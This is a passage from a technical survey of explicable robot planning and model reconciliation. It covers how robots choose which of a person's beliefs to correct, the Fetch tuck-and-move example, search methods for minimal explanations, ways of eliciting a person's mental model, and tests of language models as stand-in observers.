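Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). People other than the researchers agreed with the learned labels, and some test towers were taller than those in the training set. But Zhang and colleagues chose test problems where the optimal plan was likely to look strange, so the differences would probably be smaller across ordinary jobs. The only label was "building tower", so the method just had to decide whether each action helped to build the tower. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can learn richer interpretations, such as those in the rover example.

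### Being able to label an action doesn't mean expecting it

Chakraborti and colleagues point out that people can name an action's purpose without having expected the action. The rover's move to cell 1 is an example. Zhang and colleagues describe the move as unexpected, but it counts as fully explicable because the person labels it "observe". The score measures whether people can make sense of an action once they see it.

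Sometimes it is enough for a robot's behaviour to make sense. Someone checking whether the robot has broken down will be satisfied if each action has an apparent purpose. But someone who has to walk past it needs to know what it will do next, because even an action that makes sense could put them in its way if they didn't expect it.

A person can also attribute the wrong purpose to an action. If a fault had sent the rover to cell 1 and it had then happened to continue towards cell 0, the label would have been the same. Sreedharan and colleagues state in their book that the method assumes an action is explicable if the person can attach any label from the domain to it.

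Asking people a different question can make the score better reflect what they expect. In *Explicable Policy Search*, Gong and Zhang show people two pieces of behaviour and ask which one they expected more. Their method is for robots that learn by reinforcement learning, but a task planner could use the same question.

The label score and the plan distances also leave out the robot's other options, which affect surprise in Sreedharan and colleagues' Bayesian account. The share of labelled actions in a detour would not depend on how many better routes there were, unless the labellers took those routes into account.

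### When the person is part of the plan

People often work with a robot instead of just watching it. *Interactive Plan Explicability in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak and Zhang, 2019) adapts the labelling method to this situation, using a simulated search after a disaster. A person with an old floor plan tells a robot which marked location to visit next, and the robot finds its way around obstacles that aren't on the floor plan. In the 34 training runs, the system asked the person after each robot action whether that action made sense.

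Their planner estimates the remaining effort as

h = (1 − F) · N · r + r,

where F is the share of actions that the learned model predicts the person will accept, N is the length of the whole plan and r is the estimated number of steps left. If every action makes sense, F is 1 and h is just r. Suppose instead that a plan of ten actions has four left and that one of the ten makes no sense. Then h = 0.1 × 10 × 4 + 4 = 8, so this single action doubles the estimated effort and steers the search towards other plans.

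Over four test problems, the explicable plans scored 0.820, compared with 0.672 for an ordinary planner and 0.811 for plans made with real people. The explicable plans scored higher than the ordinary ones on two of the problems and the same on the other two. The scores count all of the person's actions as explicable, which Zakershahrak and Zhang admit is debatable. They left open whether such plans make a team work better.

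### One model for many people

Chakraborti and colleagues doubted that a model learned from a crowd would suit any one person, and the car study supports them. The drivers answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, and Kulkarni and colleagues built M^R_h from the majority's answers. Sixteen of the 20 drivers agreed that the car should stay in the centre of its lane except when changing lanes, so M^R_h includes this expectation even though the other four did not agree.

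The drivers were almost evenly divided on two questions. One was whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and 11 drivers said it should not. Kulkarni and colleagues left both questions out of the model. This avoids siding with either group, but it leaves the car with no expectation to follow on these questions, and whatever it does may surprise about half of its passengers.

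The regression has the same limitation. Four people labelled each training plan for the car, and the random forest learned from all their labels, so a high score doesn't show whether a particular passenger will accept the plan. With enough feedback from one person, a system could fit a model to that person, but this might take labelling on the scale of the 34 runs in the search task or the 159 samples in the car study.

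### Asking a language model

A robot could avoid most of this labelling by asking a language model how an observer would see its plan. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this idea with a September 2023 version of GPT-4. They wrote 20 short descriptions of robots, covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous behaviour in five settings. For each description, GPT-4 and 20 people answered whether the observer would see the behaviour that way.

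GPT-4's answers were close to the participants', but it did much worse after small changes to the descriptions. When Verma and colleagues added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, the right answer became "can't say", and GPT-4 gave it in only one of the 20 cases. When they blurred a video of a real Fetch robot, 15 of 20 people correctly answered "can't say".

This result is now old and concerns an old model. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude, on stories in which characters hold false beliefs. The tests included new versions of the kinds of changes that had made GPT-3 fail. Models trained to reason before answering handled these changes more consistently. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer but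 have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. The stories were not about robots, but the brittleness that Verma and colleagues found in GPT-4 is probably a poor guide to current models.

Another limitation of the 2024 test is that one of the explicability questions gives the exact route that the observer expects. In that question, a robot has to cross a grid with obstacles that the observer doesn't know about, and GPT-4 only had to compare the robot's route with the expected one. A robot in someone's kitchen would not be told what the cook expects. It could ask a language model what people usually expect, but the answer would describe people in general, and the cook might expect something different.

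## How does a robot work out which part of the human's model to correct?

When a robot explains a plan, it has to choose which of the person's beliefs to correct. Fetch and the newcomer differ on three points: moving requires a tucked arm (Arm), moving requires a lowered torso (Torso), and tucking the arm also lowers the torso (Tuck).

Fetch could tell the newcomer all three, but a more complicated robot might differ from a person's idea of it in hundreds of ways, most of which have nothing to do with the plan in question. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues treated the choice as a search problem, which they named the model reconciliation problem. It consists of M^R, M^R_h and a plan π that is optimal in M^R. The robot looks for a set of model updates that turns M^R_h into a new model, M′, in which

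C(π, M′) = C_min(M′).

Under the 2017 definition, any set of updates that narrowed the cost gap counted as an explanation, and one that closed the gap was "complete". In the 2021 article by Sreedharan and colleagues, a set of updates must be complete to count as an explanation.

To count the differences between the robot's model, M^R, and the person's model, the researchers break each into small statements, such as "move has the precondition arm-tucked" or "the starting state includes robot-at-location-1". Other statements cover goals, effects and costs. Each update to the person's model adds one statement that M^R contains or deletes one that M^R lacks, so the robot offers only corrections that it takes to be true. If the person thinks the robot has an action that it lacks, M^R lists that action with a precondition that can never hold.

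### Four requirements and four kinds of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set out four requirements for an explanation:

- Completeness: the plan is optimal in M′, so the person cannot think of a cheaper one.
- Conciseness: the explanation contains few updates.
- Monotonicity: the plan stays optimal whatever further true updates the person receives.
- Computability: the robot can find the explanation in a reasonable time.

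A complete explanation must show that the plan is possible and that no alternative the human has in mind is better. In the damaged building, the robot only has to tell the commander about the new opening, because the route through it is at least as good as the blocked route the commander expected. If the blocked route had been shorter, the commander would still wonder why the robot didn't take it, and the robot would have to mention the rubble as well.

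An explanation can be complete without being monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to school physics, where pupils learn Newton's laws first and Einstein's later. Monotonicity matters more to someone like a doctor, who may tell a patient less than they would tell a colleague but doesn't want anything the patient learns later to make the treatment look wrong.

The requirements conflict, and the paper compares four kinds of explanation that meet different combinations of them:

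| Explanation | What the robot reveals | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute | Updates for Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | Every difference in the actions that the plan uses | No | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Model patch | Every difference | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Minimally complete (MCE) | The smallest complete set | Yes | Yes | No | Not always | 1 |
| Minimally monotonic (MME) | The smallest complete and monotonic set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | 2 |

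A plan patch can leave out the belief that makes the plan look bad. Suppose the newcomer also thought Fetch could throw the block to location 2. The plan doesn't include throwing, so a plan patch wouldn't mention it, and the newcomer would still think throwing was better. A plan patch can also contain a lot of irrelevant detail about the actions it covers.

### The Fetch explanations

With three differences, there are eight possible versions of the newcomer's model, depending on which updates the robot gives. The robot's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down:

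| Updates given | Cost of the robot's plan | Cost of the best plan | Is the robot's plan optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | No |
| Arm | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso | Infinite | 4 | No |
| Tuck | 4 | 3 | No |
| Arm and Torso | Infinite | 5 | No |
| Arm and Tuck | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Torso and Tuck | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| All three | 4 | 4 | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation (MCE) is Arm, the only single update that makes the plan optimal. But the explanation can stop working when the human learns another true fact. If the newcomer reads in the manual that the torso must be lowered too, their model has Arm and Torso but not Tuck, so they still think that tucking affects only the arm. They now expect five actions, including a separate crouch, and the robot's plan looks impossible to them.

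To prevent this, the robot needs two updates. Chakraborti and colleagues give Torso and Tuck as the MME. Once the newcomer knows both, learning about Arm changes nothing. The table shows that Arm and Tuck would work equally well, because only Torso would be left to learn, and learning it does no harm. Minimal explanations need not be unique, and according to the two papers, an MCE may not be part of a given MME, though it is never larger. Here, Arm belongs to one MME but not the other.

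Someone who is going to drive Fetch should get the MME with Arm, even though the definitions treat the two MMEs as equally good. After hearing only Torso and Tuck, the newcomer would think that crouching works as well as tucking, since either lowers the torso at a cost of 1. They might then lower the torso and try to drive with the arm stretched out. That explanation justifies the robot's plan but leaves the newcomer with a wrong idea of how to operate it. User studies have also found that people judge logically equivalent explanations differently.

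### Searching from the human's model

To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues use A*, a standard search method that always continues from the cheapest option found so far. Each option here is a possible model, and its cost is the number of updates needed to reach it from M^R_h:

1. Start with M^R_h and an empty explanation.
2. Take the model with the fewest updates and compute its best plan. If the robot's plan costs no more than that, stop and return the updates.
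3. Otherwise, make a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference alone. Skip any model that the search has already examined.
4. Go back to step 2.

For Fetch, the search begins with the newcomer's model, where the robot's plan is not optimal. It then creates three models with one update each and stops when it reaches the one with the Arm update. The answer is minimal because the search examines all models with one update before any with two.

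The order of the updates doesn't matter, and each one counts the same. A designer can give some updates a higher penalty than others without changing the algorithm. If the person will drive the robot, for example, the designer could give Arm a lower penalty than Torso, and the robot would then choose the safer of the two-update explanations.

When several models have the same number of updates, the search first tries changes to actions in either the robot's plan or the plan that currently looks best. Changing any other action doesn't affect either plan's cost, so it cannot by itself make the robot's plan better than the other.

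### Searching from the robot's model

The search for an MME instead starts from M^R, where the plan is optimal, and withholds updates one at a time to find the largest set that the robot can leave unsaid. The plan must remain optimal whichever of the withheld updates the person later learns. The remaining updates make up the MME.

For Fetch, the plan remains optimal if the robot withholds only Arm or only Torso. If it withholds Tuck, the plan looks impossible, so the search can rule out every larger set of withheld updates that includes Tuck. If it withholds both Arm and Torso, the newcomer learns only Tuck and the plan again looks wasteful. The robot can therefore withhold either Arm or Torso, but must give the other two updates.

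Ruling out larger sets greatly reduces the number of models the search examines. With 10 differences between the robot's model and the human's, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible models. On four problems of this size, the search examined 128, 64, 32 and 32 of them.

### A cheaper test of optimality

Most of the computing time goes into step 2, because the planner must solve a new planning problem for every model. Chakraborti and colleagues also tried an approximate test that avoids this. It accepts a model if it meets three conditions:

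- The robot's plan reaches the goal.
- The plan has become cheaper than it was in M^R_h, or the plan the person originally expected no longer works.
- Every action in the robot's plan produces something that a later action or the goal needs.

An optimal plan always meets the last condition, since dropping a useless action would give a better plan. But a plan can meet all three conditions without being optimal, because the test compares it with only one alternative. For example, a commander who learns that the expected route is blocked may still know of a third route that looks shorter than the robot's.

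On Fetch, the approximate test gives the right answer. It rejects Torso because the robot's plan becomes impossible. It rejects Tuck because the robot's plan has the same cost as before and the newcomer's expected plan still works. It accepts Arm, which rules out the expected plan and gives the tuck a purpose.

### How long the explanations are and how long they take

The 2017 experiments used three standard planning domains: stacking blocks, controlling planetary rovers and delivering parcels. The researchers made each "human" model by deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's model at random. The table gives the range over four problems in each domain, with the search times for exact explanations:

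| | Blocks | Rovers | Parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Updates in the plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Updates in the MCE | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Updates in the MME | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time to find the MCE (seconds) | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
| Time to find the MME (seconds) | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that minimal explanations are about 20% of the full difference in some domains. This fits the rover problems and the MCEs for the blocks problems. In the parcel problems, the robot had to give four or all five of the updates, so minimising barely shortened the explanation. The plan patches in the rover problems were about as long as the full difference, although Chakraborti and colleagues count them as concise.

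Finding an MME usually took much longer than finding an MCE. The parcel problems were the exception because withholding almost any single update spoiled the plan, which ended the search quickly.

On the blocks and rovers problems, the approximate test found complete explanations the same size as those from the exact search, in nearly the same time. On two parcel problems, it cut the time from about 100 seconds to 36, but its explanations were incomplete, with three updates when the smallest complete explanation had five.

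In another test on blocks, the researchers increased the number of differences between the models from 3 to 10. The time to find an exact MCE rose from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds, nearly two hours, on another. People will not wait that long for an explanation, so the exact search is practical only when the models differ in a few ways or the robot can prepare its explanation in advance.

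Later work has sped up the search. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020), for example, uses a logic solver to find minimum explanations. But random deletions don't imitate human misunderstanding well, and these tests measure only explanation length and search speed. People may make fewer mistakes, or their mistakes may cluster around one feature of the robot, as they do with Fetch.

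### "Why not this instead?"

So far the robot has had to answer the question "why this plan?", which means defending the plan against every alternative. People often have one alternative in mind, called a foil. For a foil π′, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that the robot's plan works in M′ and that

C(π, M′) < C(π′, M′).

The robot may need fewer updates to justify its plan against one foil, an alternative plan the person proposes, than to give a complete explanation. The person can then propose another foil, and over several rounds the robot might reveal as much as a complete explanation would have.

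Sreedharan and colleagues say that a complete explanation also covers an explicit foil, which is true unless the foil ties with the robot's plan. After hearing Torso and Tuck, the newcomer could ask why Fetch didn't crouch instead of tucking. Both plans cost 4 in the newcomer's model, so the robot's plan is optimal but doesn't beat the foil. Fetch would have to add Arm to the explanation to answer the question.

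A foil can also be incomplete. For example, when someone asks why an action is missing from the plan, the foils are all the plans that include it (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*).

To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected 168 questions from 15 participants across three scenarios. There were 157 "why" questions, 6 "what" questions and 5 "how" questions. The researchers classed about 90% of the 168 as asking why the plan had one feature rather than another. Most often, in 75 questions, participants asked why an action was in the plan rather than left out. In another 35, they asked why the robot did one action rather than another at a certain point. The researchers were interested in people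 who already know the planning model well, so newcomers might ask more "what" and "how" questions.

Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by model restriction, which has four steps:

1. The person asks a question, such as "why did you break the bulbs rather than switch off the lights?"
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, here that the plan must not include breaking the bulbs.
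3. It adds the constraint to the planning model.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the person compares the new plan with the original.

If breaking the bulbs takes the robot 2 units of effort and switching off the lights takes 5, the person sees that their suggestion to switch off the lights would work but take more effort. They can accept the original plan, choose the new one or add another constraint.

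Model restriction doesn't need M^R_h, which is a big advantage when the robot knows little about the person. But Krarup and colleagues assume that the person and the planner largely agree on the actions, objects, starting state and goal, and differ mainly in their constraints and preferences. The newcomer in the Fetch example doesn't fit this assumption. If they ask why the robot tucked its arm, the system forbids tucking and finds that no plan exists, so they learn that the tuck is necessary but not what it is for. Model reconciliation gives them the reason, provided the robot knows what they believe.

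### People who cannot find the best plan

Complete explanations and the cost gap both assume that the person can work out the best plan. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest allowing a small margin of cost and comparing the robot's plan with several of the best plans in the person's model, since the person might think of any of them.

Neither change helps someone whose model is already correct but who can't follow the reasoning, because there is no difference left to correct. In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, "inference reconciliation". The robot can answer questions about single actions by tracing what each one contributes to the goal. For example, Fetch tucks its arm so that it can move, and it moves so that it can put the block down at location 2. The robot can also describe a simpler, less detailed version of the problem.

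### When nobody can compute the best plan

In some settings the planner cannot establish that a plan is optimal. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, considers systems that combine continuous change with sudden switches, such as a water tank whose level rises steadily until a valve closes. Finding an optimal plan for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Sarwar also questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

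The objection rules out the completeness test for these systems, but not model reconciliation itself. The 2020 survey defines reconciliation for any property that the robot and the person should agree on, so the robot could aim to show that its plan works or that it is better than a foil. Sarwar uses reconciliation to explain why a problem has no solution when the person thinks it has one. To do this, the method examines possible paths through the system and looks for a set of constraints that conflict, but would no longer conflict if any one were dropped. When a plan exists, Sarwar's approach resembles model restriction because it adds the person's suggestion to the model, plans again and compares the results.

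### Asking a language model for the changes

An exact search treats all sets of updates of the same size as equally good, even if some would seem odd to a person. A language model might pick out the more natural ones, and might also avoid the long search.

Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, tested this idea on a related task. They gave GPT-4 planning problems that had no solution, or plans that didn't work, and asked for reasonable changes to the starting state that would fix them. In a travel problem, for example, starting a bus service between neighbouring cities would be reasonable, but starting one between distant cities would not. GPT-4's changes made 399 of 564 unsolvable problems solvable, but only 136 of those 399 answers were reasonable. It did better when it had a specific plan to repair, with 493 of 563 answers working and 264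 of those being reasonable.

Language models have improved a lot since then. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, used 12 planning domains into which earlier researchers had put random errors, much as Chakraborti and colleagues damaged their human models. They compared language models with a conventional algorithm, which looked for the smallest repair that made every test plan behave correctly. They scored each repair by how well it matched the original errors, with 1 for a perfect match. The algorithm scored 0.49 and the best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87. The language model could use the names of actions and facts as clues, whereas the algorithm ignored them and chose arbitrarily among equally small repairs.

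The language model's repairs passed 82% of the test plans on average and only 6% in one domain. Its best setting reached 92%. The algorithm's repairs pass all the test plans by design. For a robot's explanation, a failed test would mean the plan still looked wrong to the person after they had accepted every update.

A robot could guard against this by discarding any proposed update that contradicts M^R and then running one optimality test on the result, instead of the hundreds that a full search may need. Caglar and colleagues likewise recommend pairing a language model with a program that validates its answers. These checks would confirm whether the explanation is complete, but not whether it is the shortest. Neither study tested explanations for people, so how well this would work is unknown.

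Both the exact search and this check require M^R_h. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) criticises model reconciliation for assuming that the system knows in advance how the recipient will act and what the true, unchanging state of the world is. The first criticism is fair to the 2017 paper, which takes the human's model as given. The second is less fair, because the 2021 article allows M^R to be mistaken.

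*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* starts from the person's question, so it doesn't need a full M^R_h. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model checks whether the robot knows of such an object, whether the action is available, whether the robot can currently see the object, and whether a precondition is unmet. The robot's explanation is based on the first check that accounts for the problem.

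The researchers tested this method on 24 recorded situations, running each three times. The system explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of these names raised the accuracy for unmet preconditions to 92%. The method explains why the robot can't perform a single action, but not why a whole plan is better than the alternatives, which the researchers left for future work.

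## How does a robot learn what the human believes about it?

The searches in the last section start from M^R_h, the person's mental model of the robot, which a robot rarely has. The robot usually can't learn this model by watching the person work because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book, people's behaviour shows what they can do and what they want, not what they think of the robot. Someone carrying a block across a room doesn't show whether they think Fetch has to tuck its arm first.

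Systems that infer a person's goal have the same gap. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together, and a language model predicts how the person would act under each goal they might have. The robot compares these predictions with what the person does. The robot can then infer what the person is trying to build, but not what they expect of the robot, so it has to get M^R_h some other way or plan without it.

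### A model that used to be right

This is easiest when the person and the robot once had the same model. In the damaged building, the commander and the robot both start with the blueprint. The robot can keep the blueprint as its estimate of the commander's model while it updates its own map, and it may have to explain any difference between the two.

*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a similar case. A worker who knows a company's old robot, which could drive with its arm out, treats the new one the same way. The old robot's planning model is then a good first guess at M^R_h.

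This source assumes that the person knew the old model well and has learned nothing since. But the commander may never have studied part of the blueprint, or may have heard about the rubble from someone else. In one version of the book's example, the robot is unsure whether the commander knows the state of each of two paths, whether they know that the robot can't use its hands, and whether they know that clearing rubble takes hands. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 possible models.

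### Assuming a typical user

If the person and the robot never shared a model, the designer can assume a typical model for the person. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest treating the person's model as a simplified copy of the robot's, with some facts removed wherever they occur. Removing "arm tucked" and "torso lowered" from Fetch's model leaves a move action that only requires the robot to be in the right place, which is close to what the newcomer believes.

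Removing facts never makes a valid plan invalid, so the robot's plan still works in the simplified model and the robot only has to answer the person's suggestions. If the newcomer suggests skipping the tuck, the robot puts back "arm tucked", so moving requires a tucked arm and the suggested plan fails. The robot doesn't need to mention the torso. Removing every fact gives the model of someone who knows nothing about the task and thinks any plan would work.

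The assumption fails when the person believes something false. The commander thinks there is a wall where the robot sees an opening, so the robot's plan looks impossible to the commander. Sreedharan and colleagues address this by letting the person ask about any step that seems impossible.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* uses a different typical model, in which the user knows the robot's actions exactly and is unsure only about its goal and the starting state. This suits an operator who meets a familiar robot in a warehouse corridor, but not a newcomer to Fetch, whose mistakes are all about its actions.

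### What a robot's appearance leads people to expect

A designer might also guess what newcomers believe from the way the robot looks. Kopecka and Such tested part of this idea in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*. In November 2023 they showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, with 60 people per robot. Each participant wrote the explanations they would expect that robot to give for 10 household actions, drawn at random from a list of 26. The researchers sorted the 1,800 explanations by whether they implied mental capacities such as thinking, perceiving or wanting:

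| Robot | Human-likeness score (out of 100) | Explanations implying mental capacities |
|---|---|---|
| HSR, a wheeled robot with one arm | 9.85 | 64% |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 45.92 | 72% |
| Nadine, a lifelike android | 96.95 | 74% |

The correlation with appearance was significant but weak (ρ = 0.176, p = 0.018), and the researchers did not correct for the many tests they ran. No individual capacity rose significantly. Participants were also less likely to expect more human-looking robots to say that the user had told them to do something (ρ = −0.157, p = 0.035).

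The coding was generous, since it counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as a perception, though people might say either about a simple machine. Even so, the result suggests that newcomers expect almost any household robot to have purposes and knowledge, and that its appearance changes this expectation only a little.

### Asking the person

The robot can also ask. Grover and colleagues think that describing preconditions and effects would be too taxing for most people, so their robot sets a small planning task instead. To find out what someone thinks Fetch needs before it can move, it asks how Fetch should get from room A to room B:

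| What the person thinks moving requires | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso | Move |
| A lowered torso | Crouch, move |
| A tucked arm | Tuck, move |
| Both | Crouch, tuck, move |

The answers reveal less than they appear to in the table. In Grover and colleagues' model of this example, tucking also lowers the torso, so "tuck, move" is an optimal plan for all of the last three rows. Only someone who thinks, like the newcomer, that tucking doesn't lower the torso would need to add the crouch. The robot can get a clearer answer by changing the starting point. If Fetch starts with its arm tucked and its torso raised, only a person who thinks the torso must be lowered will add a step before moving.

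The method can also use yes-or-no questions about whether a task is possible. Such questions require a task that is possible without the disputed precondition and impossible with it. No such task exists for Fetch, because it can always tuck its arm.

Grover and colleagues assume that the person's true model is among those the robot is considering and that the person answers with an optimal plan. Questions can also change the beliefs they are meant to measure. In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues' book, the robot asks, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" A commander who didn't know about the collapse would learn of it from the question.

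### Learning from dialogue

People also reveal beliefs when they argue with a system. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) assigns a probability to each set of beliefs the user might hold and updates it after every argument. If the user gives an argument a probability p of being true, the sets of beliefs that agree with it together get probability p, and the others get 1 − p.

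In the paper's example, there are eight equally likely sets of beliefs, and two of them agree with the AI's first argument. The user reports a confidence of 0.6, which the method converts to a probability of 0.67 because people tend to distort probabilities when they state their confidence, each in a different way. The two sets that agree now have a probability of 0.335 each, and the other six have 0.055 each. The user then replies with a counterargument that has a probability of 0.9 and agrees with two of those six, which rise to 0.45 each.

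Tang and colleagues tested the method on 184 people who discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue, and the method predicted their rankings. Its predictions were better than those of two earlier methods in every round tested. They were also better than those of a version without the personal adjustment in rounds two to four, but not in round five (p = 0.426). The adjustment made no significant difference to predictions of how much participants believed each argument (p = 0.569). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from updating the probabilities rather than from the personal adjustment.

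Participants chose each counterargument from three prepared ones, which made their beliefs easy to track. A robot would have to translate free speech into logic, which Tang and colleagues left to future work. Its user's beliefs would also concern actions and costs instead of a venue.

### Learning from how people treat the robot

A robot can learn little about M^R_h from a person's ordinary work, but it can learn more from how they behave towards it. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied people teaching a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards in *What Do You Think I Think?*. A teacher who thinks the agent has understood will stop giving useful examples. The agent keeps several models of the teacher, some with common biases, and favours those that best predict the teacher's choices. If the teacher seems to overestimate what the agent knows, the agent names the rule they seem to be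 teaching, such as sorting by shape, and adds that it hasn't yet ruled out another, such as sorting by how the shapes are filled in.

In a study with 30 people, teachers chose more informative cards after this kind of feedback than after two statements from agents that did not model the teacher's beliefs. They also rated the feedback as more useful (3.62 against 3.14 for both comparison agents). But the sessions were no shorter, the teachers were no more confident, and many could not tell the agents apart. The method covers just two biases and a very simple task. It also estimates only one part of M^R_h, what the person thinks the agent knows.

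### Doing without a model of the person's beliefs

*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does not represent the person's beliefs. It learns only to predict whether a step will make sense to people once they have received certain messages. In earlier work, people labeled each action with the task it seemed to serve. Here the label is just "explicable" or "inexplicable", and it can change as the person learns more.

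Their example is a warehouse robot that takes boxes to a chute. It sometimes makes a detour to station 1, where it recharges and where fragile boxes have to be inspected. A new employee finds the detours puzzling. Explaining the puzzling action may not help: if the robot says that it recharges at the station, an employee who thinks its battery is full will still be confused. The method works as follows:

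1. The designers write a set of messages, each stating a fact from the robot's model, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station 1".
2. Raters receive some of the messages, chosen at random, and watch the robot. They label each step as explicable or inexplicable.
3. A decision tree learns to predict the label from the robot's state, its action and the messages the rater has received.
4. When the robot has to explain its behaviour, it uses the tree to predict the labels under different sets of messages.
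5. It chooses the set m that minimises cost(m) + α · (number of steps predicted to be inexplicable after m), where α sets how much a puzzling step matters.

Suppose each message carries a penalty of 1, the detour counts as one puzzling step, and the inspection message is enough to explain it. At α = 2, the penalty is 2 for silence and 1 for the message, so the robot gives the message. At α = 0.5, the penalty for silence is only 0.5, so the robot says nothing.

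Sreedharan and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a robot that had a full battery and a fragile box. Participants watched eight runs, the first without any explanation. The researchers excluded the seven of 45 participants who found nothing inexplicable in the first run. The tree's predictions for the other 38 were 93.5% accurate in cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the test set.

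The tree also produced a shorter explanation than the formal definition requires. A minimally complete explanation has to state both that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. The tree predicted that the second fact would be enough, since people could work out the first.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because most steps in a delivery are ordinary moves and a system that always answered "explicable" might also score well. The researchers also gave everyone the same facts and a short test beforehand to make their starting beliefs similar. The method assumes that future users will resemble the raters, but the seven exclusions show that even a prepared group can vary.

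The robot also cannot tell from a label why a step makes sense to someone. A newcomer who accepts Fetch's tuck after one message may still think that the torso can stay raised while the robot drives, and the tree would not detect this. The method does not require the messages to be true either, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a troubling similarity between explanations and lies.

### Sorting people into types

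*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) relaxes the assumption that users are alike. For each rater, the system finds the smallest set of messages that makes all the robot's steps explicable, then groups raters who need similar sets. It tries different numbers of groups and stops when adding another would do little to reduce disagreement within groups.

With a new user, the robot starts out unsure of the user's type and updates its estimate as the user labels each step. If a step puzzles only one type of user, the robot can leave it unexplained and learn the type from the user's reaction.

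In simulations, the system recovered the right groups in every setting except one, where two types of user had found every step they saw explicable and so looked the same. Soni and colleagues then assigned 40 people to five types by giving them different mistaken facts about a rescue robot. Half received personalised explanations and half received explanations meant to satisfy all five types:

| | Explanations for all types | Personalised explanations | p |
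|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 120.48 | 100.85 | 0.04 |
| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
| Score out of 4 on a quiz about the robot | 2.6 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

Personalisation helped on every measure, but the test was favourable because the system had learned from simulated raters of exactly these five types, already sorted into the right groups. The study is therefore evidence that a robot can choose between known types, but not that it could discover the types among real users.

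### Language models as stand-in observers

A language model could replace the raters if it judged behaviour as people do. In Verma and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did well on plain descriptions of robots and badly on altered ones. Its answers were closer to the participants' answers than to the answer key. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.04 for the participants and 0.3 for the key. Agreeing with people matters more here than being right, because the robot needs to know what an observer will think. But the comparison covers only the overall distribution of answers, so GPT-4 could still have disagreed with people on particular cases.

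The same study shows why a model's answers need checking. The researchers gave frames from the blurred video of Fetch to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It correctly answered that it could not see the robot acting, but got the question about the robot's legibility wrong. GPT-4 also switched between "yes" and "no" when the researchers asked the same question ten times with its randomness set to the maximum.

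De Haan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models cope better with altered stories about false beliefs, but that doesn't establish that they can tell when a robot will seem odd. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they can. It had language models fill in questionnaires about conversations between people and robots, from the robot's side. The ratings of engagement were valid, but those of strangeness failed for every model tested. Rating a conversation is a different task from predicting an onlooker's surprise, but strangeness is close to what an explicable robot tries to avoid. A designer who uses a language model as the observer should therefore compare its predictions with labels from some of the robot's actual users.

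## What if the robot is unsure of the human's model, or several people are watching?

Even after asking questions or making assumptions about a typical user, a robot may be left with several possible versions of M^R_h. Suppose Fetch knows that a newcomer doesn't connect tucking the arm with moving, but doesn't know whether they have read that the torso must be lowered. If they haven't, the smallest explanation is Arm, and Tuck alone would not help. If they have, Arm fails because they would then expect a separate crouch, so they need Tuck instead.

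Giving both Arm and Tuck makes the plan optimal in either case. *Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) calls this a conformant explanation. The term comes from planning, where a conformant plan works in every situation the planner might be in.

### Annotated models

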